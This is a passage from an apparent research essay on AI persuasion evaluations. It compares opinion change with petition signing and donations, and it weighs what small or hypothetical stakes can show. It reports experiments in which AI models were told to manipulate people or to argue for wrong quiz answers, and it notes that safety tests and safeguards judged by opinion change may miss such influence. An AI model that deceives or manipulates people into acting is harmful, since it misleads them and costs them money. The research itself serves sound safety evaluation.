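According to the best estimates, of two AIs, the one that changes opinions more is hardly more likely than the other to get more signatures. But both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5, which would make opinion change a rough but useful guide. Study 1 had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was at least about 0.67, and Study 2 only if it was at least about 0.85.

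Sampling error also pulls the measured correlation towards zero. Roughly,

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of opinion effects × reliability of signing effects)

where reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that reflects real differences and not chance. Study 2 had about 1,000 people for each strategy. With samples of that size, eight equally good strategies could easily appear to differ by 4.5 points from worst to best, just by chance. The actual gap was 7.5 points. This suggests a reliability of around 0.64 for the signing effects, so even with perfectly measured opinions, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.4. Study 1 had only about 430 people per condition if the groups were equal, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 points between the best and worst of 15.

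The strategies may also have differed too little in their effects on signing for opinions to predict those differences. The weakest strategy in Study 2 had about two-thirds of the effect of the strongest, so much of the effect probably came from something all eight shared. In every persuasive chat, the AI steered the participant towards a petition that appeared on the screen moments later, whereas the control group had no such prompting. Some people may have signed just to be polite. If the request itself caused most of the effect, the differences between strategies would be small, and the correlation could be low even if changing people's opinions does make them more likely to sign.

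A comparison of very different persuaders, from a dull leaflet to the best available AI, might therefore show a stronger correlation. But that result would be of little use to a company comparing two versions of its own chatbot, because the versions are likely to differ about as little as these strategies did.

### Persuading and mobilising

There is evidence for a gap between opinion and action beyond the correlations. In the petition experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. Political campaigners make a similar distinction between persuading people who disagree and mobilising people who already agree but haven't acted.

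Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose because the strongest supporters had already given the highest rating and couldn't go any higher. They found that this didn't explain it, although the comparison between supporters and others was exploratory. Opinions followed a similar pattern in the contest between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over the humans was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was relatively low and 3.7 points among those whose agreement was relatively high. They caution that some of this difference may also reflect how much room people had to move.

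An invented example shows how mobilising can reverse a ranking. Half of the people in it support a petition, and the other half don't.

| | Average change in opinion, 0–100 scale | Supporters who sign | Others who sign | Everyone who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0 | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| AI that persuades | +7.5 | 30% | 4% | 17% |
| AI that mobilises | 0 | 60% | 2% | 31% |

The persuading AI shifts each opponent's opinion by 15 points but leaves most of them far from signing. The mobilising AI changes nobody's opinion but nearly doubles the number of signatures. An opinion test would rank the persuading AI higher, even though the mobilising AI produces more signatures.

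Supporters start closer to signing, so the same increase in everyone's odds would add more signatures among them than among other people. The pattern in the petition experiments therefore doesn't prove that the AI influenced supporters more strongly. It does mean that most of the extra signatures can come from people whose opinions an AI doesn't need to change.

A chatbot could also get a man to move his savings into cryptocurrency without changing his answer to any question about it, if he already thinks it will make him rich but has never got round to buying any. A sceptic whose rating rises from 20 to 45 after a long argument would probably leave his savings where they were.

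### What older research found

Research on persuasion before chatbots mostly found a closer link between opinion and action, though some of it didn't measure the effect of changing someone's opinion. In *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, Kraus combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behavior. That correlation compares people with one another. People who are keen on cycling are more likely to cycle to work, but they may also live closer to the office and own better bicycles. An advertisement that made other people equally keen wouldn't give them those advantages, so they might still cycle less.

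Experiments that change people's minds are more relevant. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intention to do something. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, a meta-analysis on health, found that interventions that changed attitudes also changed behaviour.

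These results are good evidence against the claim that changing minds has no effect on behaviour. They are weaker evidence about which persuader will affect behaviour most. To be included, each of the 47 experiments had to strengthen intentions, which excluded any treatment that got people to act without first changing their intentions. Some of the strategies in Study 2 seem to have done something similar, getting people to act without first changing their opinions.

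The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021), which examined 317 studies comparing different versions of a message, covering 22 kinds of variation. One version's advantage over another was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour, and O'Keefe recommends them as a convenient way to choose between messages. If that holds for AI, developers can rank their models' persuasiveness without measuring behaviour.

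O'Keefe's evidence covers far more comparisons than the petition experiments, which makes it less vulnerable to chance. But measures of attitudes and behaviour can easily give similar results when the differences between messages are all small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies and reached the conclusion in their title, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. If two versions of a message change attitudes about equally and behaviour about equally, the two measures will agree, but this doesn't show that attitudes can identify a version that is better at changing behaviour.

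The wording of the question could also explain part of the disagreement. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people whether they supported a petition and its organisation, not whether they intended to sign. Kraus found that attitudes predict behaviour better when researchers measure both at the same level of detail, and supporting a cause is much less specific than signing a petition today with one's name and email address. A researcher who can't measure behaviour would probably learn more by asking "Would you sign this now?" than by asking about the issue. The petition experiments do not show whether even that question would have ranked the eight strategies correctly.

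### Outside the paid session

The participants could sign moments after the chat, while many important actions come days or weeks later. David Rand, a Cornell University professor who co-wrote several studies of chatbots and political opinion, told the news agency AFP that about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. About one in 25 American respondents in one of the experiments changed how they said they would vote, but Rand added that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). An AI could have a large effect on a petition signed straight away and a much smaller one on an election a month later.

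The researchers also paid people to talk to the AI, whereas outside an experiment it first has to get their attention. In 2023 Change.org, a large petition website, introduced an AI tool for writing petitions. The tool launched in the United States, Britain and Canada several weeks before it did in Australia, which let researchers at Cornell compare how petitions changed in countries with and without it. They analysed 1.5 million petitions, as AGI's *L’IA allunga le petizioni online, ma non porta più firme* (2026) reports. The tool made petitions longer and more alike, but no more likely to reach ten signatures. The share that got at least one comment within 30 days fell by about 5%. Among 4,611 people who had posted petitions both before and after the tool arrived, results got worse on average.

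The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier studies had found AI-written text persuasive. They suggest that AI-assisted petitions were less specific, and that people who let AI do the writing may care less about promoting their petition. Most people sign a petition because someone they trust shared it with them, so better writing won't help if nobody passes it on.

This result doesn't contradict the large increases in signing after a chat. The Change.org tool used 2023 AI, and it only helped with the writing and never talked to potential signers. But the result is a reason not to apply an increase of 12.8 or 19.7 points to everyone who comes across a petition, since those figures apply to people who have already spent time in a conversation about it.

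### Ranking models by opinion alone

Much of the best-known research on AI persuasion ranks models and prompts by how far they change opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 language models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. A study of this size can show which methods change opinions, but the petition experiments give good reason to doubt that the same methods would be the most effective at getting people to act.

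Researchers already use such rankings to design new tests. In the contest with elite debaters, they told the AI to supply information because earlier work had found this the best way to change opinions. That was sensible for a contest about opinions, but a safety test has to find out how much an AI could do if misused, and someone who wants signatures or money won't care whether the target's opinion changes. If testers choose their prompt by its effect on opinions, they may underestimate what the model can do. In Study 2, the strategy that changed opinions most fell 7.5 points short of the best strategy for getting people to sign, although the true gap is probably smaller because chance exaggerates the distance between the top and bottom of any ranking.

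Safeguards could fail in the same way. A developer who stopped a model from flooding people with political facts might see its effect on opinions fall sharply and consider the problem solved. But the model could still appeal to outrage or regret, and in Study 2 those appeals got at least as many signatures as facts did.

Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by measuring petitions and donations as well as beliefs. But when a Gemini model's highest odds ratio is for belief change, as it was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, that figure can't be treated as an upper limit on the model's effect on behaviour, so the results for each action have to be judged separately.

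Even then, an experiment that measures easy actions may not predict whether an AI can persuade people to take more demanding ones. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues call the actions they measured relatively low-cost, and suggest testing persuasion on vaccination, diet and the news people follow. Supporters who haven't signed a petition have often just not got round to it, and a well-timed request from an AI may be enough. With £300 of their own money at stake, they have a better reason to hold back, so a strategy that persuaded them to sign might not persuade them to give money. In the contest with professional canvassers, however, the AI raised more in real donations than the canvassers did.

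## What small donations and bonuses show

In the donation contest, people who talked to the AI or to a canvasser each had £1 to keep or give away. Giving it away was a bigger sacrifice than moving a slider, but only slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues paid these people about £12 an hour, so the pound was worth about five minutes of their time. The results apply to larger stakes only if an AI affects what people do with £1 in roughly the way it would affect what they do with £100.

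A donation also differs from most of the losses people fear from AI, because the donor knows what it will cost. A fraud victim, for example, would refuse if he knew what he was about to lose. To test whether people notice when an AI misleads them, researchers need a different kind of stake, such as a bonus for accurate answers.

The table lists the main AI studies in which targets could give up money. The results from Akbulut and colleagues are for an AI instructed to manipulate.

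| Study | What the target could lose | How much | Source of the money | Real or ostensible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy | A bonus, given to a campaign group | Up to £3 | Windfall | Ostensible | 14.7% gave, against 12.1% of the control group (could be chance) |
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | Part of a bonus, through a bad investment | Up to 50p | Windfall | Ostensible | 62.3% invested, against 52.1% |
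| Akbulut and colleagues, health | A bonus, swapped for a supplement | Up to the whole bonus | Windfall | Ostensible | 11.0% swapped, against 9.7% (could be chance) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A bonus, given to Save the Children | Up to £1 | Windfall | Real | AI raised giving by 21.3 pp of the bonus, canvassers by 6.6 pp |
| Maier and colleagues | A lottery prize, given to a malaria charity | Up to £97, for winners only | Windfall | Real | £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice, £30.4 with no advice (could be chance) |

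In every row, the money came from the researchers. Nobody could lose anything that they had owned before the study began.

### Invented charities, funds and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, covering three subjects in each of three countries. Some people read flip cards, and others chatted with one of two AIs. Both AIs had a hidden goal, such as persuading the person to support a policy. The researchers told one to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive people or make up information.

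In the policy task, British participants considered ending a tax break for private schools, building high-speed rail, or letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could give up to £3 to an organisation campaigning for the side they now favoured.

In the finance task, people thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to an AI that favoured one of the funds, and then divided the money again. The researchers locked in that final division and gave each person £1, which they could keep or invest, split the same way.

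In the health task, participants compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One worked faster or better but carried more risk. Participants could swap a fifth of their bonus for a three-day trial of the supplement they preferred, or the whole bonus for a seven-day trial.

People could also take a free step in each task, signing a petition in the policy task or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser in the other two.

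The next table gives odds ratios compared with the flip cards. The first number in each cell is for the AI instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the AI instructed not to deceive. A dagger (†) marks a result compatible with no effect at 95% confidence.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46, 1.39 | 4.76, 3.53 | 1.04†, 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10, 1.83 | 3.44, 3.05 | 1.42, 0.79† |
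| Took the free step | 1.34, 1.25 | 1.20†, 1.16† | 1.07†, 1.05† |
| Committed money | 1.25†, 1.25† | 1.52, 1.38 | 1.16†, 1.02† |

People's beliefs changed in all three subjects, though not always in the AI's favour. In health, the manipulative AI got more people to change sides than the cards did, but the other AI was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Finance was the only subject in which the AIs clearly affected what people did with their money.

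It would be easy to conclude that the AI could change opinions about policy but couldn't get people to pay for them. The figures don't quite support that. If the two AI groups are combined, 14.6% of people donated after a chat about policy, compared with 12.1% after the cards. The difference is 2.6 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.3, so the AIs probably did raise donations a little. (That margin doesn't allow for the number of outcomes that the researchers tested.)

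The comparison between the petition and the donation is more informative, because the same people faced both after the same conversation. The manipulative AI raised the share who signed from 33.6% to 40.3%, or 6.7 points, and the share who donated by only 2.6 points. The odds ratios were almost the same, however, at 1.34 for signing and 1.25 for donating. Far fewer people were willing to act when it cost them up to £3, but there is little sign that the cost made them harder to influence.

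Part of the rise in donations may have come from people changing sides rather than becoming more willing to give. The researchers counted only donations to the AI's side, and people could donate only to the side they ended up on, so each person the AI won over was one more who could make a donation that counted. If everyone who began on the AI's side stayed there, about 77% of people finished on that side after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 69% after reading the cards. If they were no more generous than people on that side in the control group, the larger share alone would account for about 1.5 points of the 2.6-point rise in donations.

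### A bet worth taking

The finance task seems to show that people with money at stake are easier to persuade when they hope to gain, but the stake was unusual because they could win £1 and lose only 50p. Their £1 would double if the chosen investments returned more than 5%, halve if they lost more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. If it had a 50% chance of doubling and a 50% chance of halving, it would become £1.25 on average.

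The odds looked even better for cautious investors. According to its description, the steady fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one. On those figures, anyone with at least 87% of the money in the steady fund could double the £1 in a good year and would lose none of it in a bad one. Nearly half of the control group still kept the £1.

The AI got more people to accept a good bet, which is very different from getting them to accept a bad one. It may just have helped them understand the offer. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation let people engage with the technical details more deeply than flip cards did. A test of investment fraud would need a bet that looks good but is bad, so that a careful person has a reason to refuse.

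The difference between finance and policy also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds ratios. The manipulative AI raised investing by 10.3 points and donating by 2.6, a gap too large to be due to chance. But the odds ratios, 1.52 and 1.25, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. About half of the people considering an investment were ready to say yes without an AI's help, while only about one in eight made a donation that counted, so the same increase in the odds would change more answers in finance.

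Other differences between the tasks could also explain the results. The AIs changed beliefs most in finance, so they may have been more persuasive there regardless of the stakes. The flip cards they competed with were more persuasive in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. After reading them, 46% of the people who began on the other side changed their minds, compared with 35% in finance and 31% in policy. People also found the AIs less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health. To isolate the effect of hoping for a gain, researchers would have to give everyone the same conversation about the same subject, then let a random half donate and the other half invest.

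### Doubting what the researcher says

The charities, funds and supplements didn't exist, so all three stakes were ostensible. Akbulut and colleagues argue that even a small ostensible loss is worth measuring, because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

But an invented charity works only if nobody looks it up, so in the policy task the researchers prohibited participants from leaving the browser window during the study. This stopped them from checking, which is one of the main defences that real stakes might prompt people to use. Someone about to send £3,000 to an organisation with no website, address or record of its existence has a good chance of finding that out first.

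The deception might also fail. If some people doubt that the money is real, an experiment measures a mixture of two effects:

measured effect = b × effect on believers + (1 − b) × effect on doubters

Suppose that half of the participants in an experiment believe that real money is at stake, and the other half think they have nothing to lose. If an AI raises donations by 2 points in the first group and by 10 points in the second, the experiment will show an average effect of 6 points. This is three times the effect on people who believe that their money is at stake.

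Some participants doubt what researchers tell them, even when it is true. Maier and colleagues assured everyone that their study involved no deception, yet only 64% of those who chatted with a person believed that it was a person. Everyone who chatted with an AI believed that it was an AI.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 299 people to split an imaginary £5 with a stranger. They randomly assigned each participant one of three descriptions of the lack of payment. Before deciding on a split, participants estimated the chance that somebody would receive real money.

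| What participants read | Average estimate of the chance | Share who expected no money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the situation | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
| Payments are hypothetical | 30% | Under 30% | £1.64 |
| The money is not real | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

Most people who read that the payments were hypothetical still thought they might be real. This weakens some of the evidence that hypothetical and real stakes produce the same choices. If many people in the hypothetical group thought they might be paid, the two groups faced more similar stakes than the researchers intended, so the researchers could have missed an effect of real payment.

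The people with the plainest instructions gave the most, and significantly more than those who read the word "hypothetical". That fits the idea that people give more when it costs them nothing. But the people who only had to imagine the situation were the most likely to expect real money and did not give the least, so belief in the payment can't fully explain how much people gave.

It is hard to tell how many people in the policy task believed the £3 was real. Only 12% of the control group made a donation that counted, which suggests that most people didn't treat it as play money to give away freely. But someone who suspects a charity is fake may also see no point in pretending to support it. The simplest remedy is to ask people, after they have chosen, how likely they thought it was that the money would go where the researcher said, and then check whether the AI's effect was different among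 those who were sure it would.

### A pound for Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by using a real charity and carrying out the donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, and offered them £140 an hour and prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give people concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

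Of the experiment's 2,888 targets, 1,528 chatted with the AI, 1,019 with a canvasser, and 341 with an AI about a neutral topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted ten minutes. Each person then chose how much of the £1 to give away.

The AI raised the average gift by 21.3p compared with the neutral chat (plausible range 16.6p to 26.0p), while the canvassers raised it by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p). This is good evidence that an AI can change what people do with real money and not just what they say. The AI's effect was far larger than in the petition experiments, where AI raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus, perhaps because here it was raising money for a well-known charity and was instructed to do only that.

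Most of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts rather than more donors. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with a canvasser. Even if all those extra donors had given the full £1, they would have added only 6p per person to a lead of 14.7p. The rest must have come from people giving more than they would have given to a canvasser. It is easy to give 80p of £1 instead of 50p, but giving an extra 30% of £300 would cost £90, and people might well think about that differently.

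In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers contacted the same people again and offered them a new £1 bonus. By then they could not detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more than people who had talked to a canvasser, but the true difference could be anywhere from 2.2p less to 5.0p more. The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up.

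The effect on political opinions in the team's other experiments lasted better. It fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points a median of ten months later, but was still detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That argument doesn't apply to the donations. People may have changed their minds about the charity and later forgotten why, or they may have given partly because somebody had just spent ten minutes asking them to.

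The fading matters more to a charity that relies on monthly gifts than to a fraudster. The charity needs its donors to stay convinced, while the fraudster needs only one payment and can ask for it soon after the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as consequential but low-stakes, and say that the results may differ for large or recurring gifts. By comparison, the firm AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, who gave an average of about £36.50 of their own money.

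### Where money starts to matter

Before relying on £1 tests, it would help to know whether people treat £1 as money. The experiment on imaginary payment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues followed two larger ones that bear directly on this. In the first, 1,195 people in Britain divided £1 between themselves and a stranger. The researchers randomly assigned them to real payment, a one-in-ten chance of payment, or imaginary money. In the second, 308 people did the same with £5.

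| Payment | Share of £1 given away | Share of £5 given away |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary | About 42% | 41% |
| One person in ten paid | About 42% | 42% |
| Everyone paid | About 42% | 31% |

When people had £1 to divide, the average gift was the same whether the money was real or hypothetical. When they had £5, the average gift was about a quarter smaller with real money. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people find £1 too small to care about, so they divide a real pound as if it were hypothetical.

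In these experiments, a real stake of £1 removed none of the insincere generosity on average, and a difference appeared only at £5. This counts against the hope, based on Camerer and Hogarth's review, that even a small real stake would remove most of it.

Real money changed the pattern of gifts at £1. When the pound was imaginary, more people chose a roughly equal split and slightly fewer gave everything away. An even split is the obvious choice for someone who wants to seem fair without thinking hard, so imaginary money may have made people more conventional rather than more generous. The average gift alone would not show this difference.

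The £5 experiment had only about 100 people per group, so it needs repeating. Its comparison of real and imaginary £5 is sound because people were assigned at random. Comparing it with the £1 experiment is less reliable, because it took place four years later, with older participants and without the tasks that came first in the £1 experiment, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The difference between £1 and £5 does agree with earlier research, though. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite work by Larney and others in which people gave away a smaller share as the sum grew. They also note that people gave away 28% on average in Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, well below the 42% in their own £1 experiment.

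All these figures are averages, though, and an AI may still increase donations by the same proportion whether people have £1 or £100 to give. But if £1 is too little to stop people giving out of politeness, a £1 donation is a poor test of whether an AI's influence goes beyond politeness. A minimum of £5 would probably be better for that test. In the petition experiments, the AI still had an effect when people had £2 or £4 to give, which is mildly reassuring, though those sums are just below the amount at which real money made a difference here.

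### A small chance of £97

Lotteries seem to make large stakes affordable. Maier and colleagues asked people to decide how to split a £97 prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won it. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. Of the 572 participants, about 423 made a decision and the rest gave advice.

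On average, people rated the AI's advice 5.0 for how convincing it was, compared with 3.5 for human advice. They also found the AI more rational and trustworthy, and said it had changed their minds slightly more. But they didn't donate more after talking to it. The average gift was £25.8 with AI advice and £30.4 with no advice, and the true effect of the AI could plausibly be anything from £10 less to £1 more.

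Nobody had told the AI to persuade, so this result does not show that persuasion disappears when real money is involved. The AI had only a description of the decision and an instruction to stay on topic. It mostly went along with people's existing plans, affirming them in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. When asked directly how to divide the money, with nobody to advise, the same model gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

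The study therefore can't show that an AI trying to raise money would fail to persuade people with £97 at stake. It does show that people can find an AI very convincing without changing what they do. People naturally find an adviser sensible when it agrees with them, so researchers shouldn't use ratings of convincingness to measure persuasion.

The size of the stake is also less clear than it looks. A lottery prize has an expected value:

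expected stake = prize × chance of winning

Maier and colleagues don't report the odds of winning or the number of prizes. If there was one prize for all 423 decision-makers, the expected stake was £97 ÷ 423, or about 23p, and a promise to give away £30 of the prize would cost 7p on average. About one person in 97 would have to win for the expected stake to match the £1 in the Save the Children experiment.

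Whether the expected stake is the right measure depends on how people think about lotteries. A careful person would reason that her decision matters only if she wins, and that she would then be giving away real money, so she should choose as if she already had the £97. A less careful person might feel that the money will never arrive and give it away freely.

The £5 experiment suggests that many people are closer to the second description. People with a one-in-ten chance of being paid gave 42%, the same as people with imaginary money, while people who were certain of payment gave 31%. A one-in-ten chance of £5 is worth 50p, which may be too little to care about. But Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Umer, which concluded that students in laboratories behave similarly whether all or only some of them are paid. They also cite a study by Ahles and others, in which paying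 one person in ten, or one in a hundred, didn't change what people would pay for goods.

In the malaria experiment, people who received no advice gave 31% of the £97 prize to charity, about the same share as people gave to a stranger on the internet when dividing a real £5. They might have given more if they had thought of the £97 as imaginary. The comparison is only suggestive, because people may treat a charity differently from a stranger.

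Lotteries are probably safer when their expected value is worth having. A one-in-ten chance of £300 has an expected value of £30, far more than the £5 at which real money made people less generous. The experiment with a £300 stake could therefore use a lottery, but it would be cautious to treat the result as evidence about a £30 stake until someone has compared the lottery with certain payment.

### The researcher's money and the target's own

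People could be easier to talk out of £5 from a bonus than £5 of their own savings. An AI asking for part of a bonus only has to suggest a good use for it, whereas a donation from a woman's bank account competes with her rent, her holiday and her wish to save. On the other hand, an AI can frighten her about the safety of her savings, but it can't frighten her about a bonus in the same way.

Participants in the AI studies may not have seen their bonuses as pure windfalls. Akbulut and colleagues described the £3 as a guaranteed bonus, and people who take online studies for a living could reasonably see that as wages. But none of the experiments varied where the money came from, so they can't show how much the source matters.

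Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could give half of the participants a surprise £5 bonus just before asking for a donation. The other half would earn £5 for 25 minutes of dull typing, at the usual rate of £12 an hour, and receive it a day before the request. Within each half, some people would talk to a persuasive AI and others would have a neutral chat. If the AI raised donations from the bonus much more than donations from the wages, tests with windfalls would overstate its effect on donations of earned money.

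### From a small donation to a large one

To show that a £1 donation predicts a £100 one, an experiment would have to randomise the sum as well as the persuader. The margins of error in the Save the Children experiment imply that the standard deviation of gifts was about 40% of the bonus. With that much variation, the new experiment would need about 1,820 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the effect from 21 percentage points at £1 to 10.5 at £100. If half of them received a real £100 to keep or give away and the other half received £1, the bonuses would cost about £92,000.

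The same money would create much higher stakes in Nairobi, where $13 was about a tenth of the typical monthly income of the students in the study by Enke and colleagues. Paying that to 910 people would cost about $12,000. The results might not apply exactly to Britain, but they would show whether an AI's influence shrinks as a gift grows from trivial to painful.

Even if the effect in percentage points halved, small donations could still be useful. A developer who wants to know which of two models is more dangerous only needs the same model to raise more at both £1 and £100. Checking this would require testing many AIs or strategies at both sums, because chance can strongly affect a ranking of only eight strategies. A developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous at all also needs the size of the effect, and so would have to know how much to reduce the estimate from a £1 test.

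The most direct check would be to invite people, after the chat, to set up a monthly donation to a real charity from their own bank accounts, then ask the charity how many were still paying six months later. Few people would sign up, so the experiment would have to be large. If 1% of the control group were still giving after six months and the AI doubled that to 2%, the experiment would need about 4,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying them £12 an hour for fifteen minutes would cost about £14,000, much less than the experiment with £100 bonuses. If the researchers also gave each person a £1 bonus they could donate, they could see whether the AIs that raised the most from the bonuses also recruited the most monthly donors.

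## Experiments in which following bad advice costs the target money

Unlike a donor, someone advised to buy into a fund can't know what following the advice will cost, because that depends on whether the advice is good. Researchers can recreate this uncertainty by paying people for correct answers while a persuader argues for wrong ones. A quiz taker who rejects all advice loses money whenever the advice is good, whereas someone asked to donate a bonus can keep all of it by refusing.

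### A quiz with an adviser who may be lying

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran such a quiz with 1,242 Americans: 354 acted as persuaders and 888 answered ten two-choice questions. Some questions were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one (is the capital of Vanuatu Port Vila or Port Alba?), and some asked for forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise over two weeks.

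The researchers randomly assigned 180 quiz takers to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader, and 354 to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, they also randomized whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

The last column of the table, calculated from the average scores, shows how the persuader changed the odds of a correct answer.

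| Quiz takers | Correct answers | Difference from working alone | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 pp | Multiplied by 2.0 |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 pp | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 pp | Divided by 1.9 |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 pp | Divided by 1.4 |

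Liu and colleagues also report compliance, the share of answers that matched the persuader's side. Compliance with Claude was 88.6% when it was honest and 45.7% when it was lying, compared with 85.1% and 35.4% for human persuaders. These figures overstate the persuaders' influence, because people working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, and those answers would have matched a lying persuader's side anyway.

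Claude pushed people towards wrong answers about as strongly as towards right ones, measured in odds. The prospect of a bonus may have made quiz takers try to spot its lies, but they weren't very good at it. People who chatted with Claude averaged about 69% correct across honest and dishonest advice, slightly less than people working alone. They were more confident, though, rating themselves 79% sure of their answers on average, compared with 67% for those working alone.

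Following a liar can be reasonable for someone who expects honesty. Suppose a quiz taker thinks an answer has probability q of being right, and that her adviser is honest with probability t. If the adviser argues for that answer, she should now believe it with probability

tq ÷ [tq + (1 − t)(1 − q)]

When t is one half, this comes to q, so she learns nothing from the adviser's word alone. But if she gives an answer a 30% chance and thinks that nine advisers in ten are honest, she should think it 79% likely once the adviser argues for it, and switch. She could therefore switch to a wrong answer even if she cared a great deal about the bonus. A bigger bonus would give her more reason to wonder whether the adviser is honest, but no more information about it.

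Some quiz takers seemed to grow suspicious. Compliance with Claude's lies fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, from roughly 53% on the first to 39% on the tenth, while compliance with its honest advice didn't clearly fall. After people stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, their compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Liu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that people caught the AI lying about something they knew and then trusted it less on other questions. A fraudster could avoid this by sticking to one subject that the victim knows nothing about.

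A follow-up with 559 people replaced the forecasts with questions about conspiracy theories and finance, such as whether gold has grown faster than US stocks over the past century. Another AI model, DeepSeek v3, raised participants' accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones.

### How much the quiz takers could lose

Only the most accurate quiz takers received the £10 bonus, which was on top of a £5 fee for taking part. Liu and colleagues gave 50 bonuses to the 708 people who had a persuader and 25 to the 180 who worked alone, an average of 71p per person with a persuader and £1.39 per person without one. If people working alone tried harder because they knew they had better odds, comparing the two groups would slightly exaggerate the damage done by lies and understate the benefit of honest advice.

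Because the number of prizes was fixed, the persuaders could only change who won them. The 708 quiz takers would have received £500 in total however badly Claude misled them. The study therefore can't show how much money deception cost them, and Liu and colleagues report its effect on accuracy but not on earnings. If they had paid 50p for each correct answer, a 15-point drop in accuracy would have cost people about 7.5p for each question on which Claude lied.

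A prize for the best scores also gives little incentive to people who think they have fallen behind. Kaur and colleagues quote another study that gave bonuses to only the two best performers.

Every quiz taker had a chance of a bonus, so there was no unpaid group for comparison. The experiment shows that an AI can mislead people who would gain by being right, but it can't show whether the bonus made them more careful. The best evidence on that still comes from the studies of film details by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which a small stake seemed to reduce the harm from wrong AI answers. A stake might help less against an AI that has a reply to every doubt.

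Adding an unpaid group to the quiz would be fairly cheap. If answers varied as much as in the original study, about 1,450 quiz takers would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect if a bonus halved the damage from Claude's lies, from 15 points to 7.5. But the researchers would have to let people look things up to measure the full effect of a bonus. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and gave people at most three minutes per question.

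### A dollar for acting on someone else's values

Unlike quiz questions, most policy questions have no right answer, so it's hard to pay people for getting them right. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* by assigning values to the targets. In their second experiment, they might tell a target to favor safety in AI, oppose fast development and be indifferent to public trust. She then chose between three policy proposals and could earn $1 by picking the one that best fit those values.

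Each proposal could affect all three things, which made nine facts in total. The persuader, either a person or OpenAI's o3 model, knew all nine, while the target was missing four. The researchers set up every game so that the target would at first prefer one proposal (say, C), would switch to the persuader's proposal (A) if she learned only two particular facts, and would prefer the third (B) if she learned everything. A persuader could therefore win without lying, by telling her those two facts and leaving out the others.

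In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that followed its assigned values exactly. In the third, the targets were people acting on their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. In half of the games, the persuader could see the target's values and the information it already had.

| Target | Human persuader, values hidden | o3, values hidden | Human persuader, values shown | o3, values shown |
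|---|---|---|---|---|
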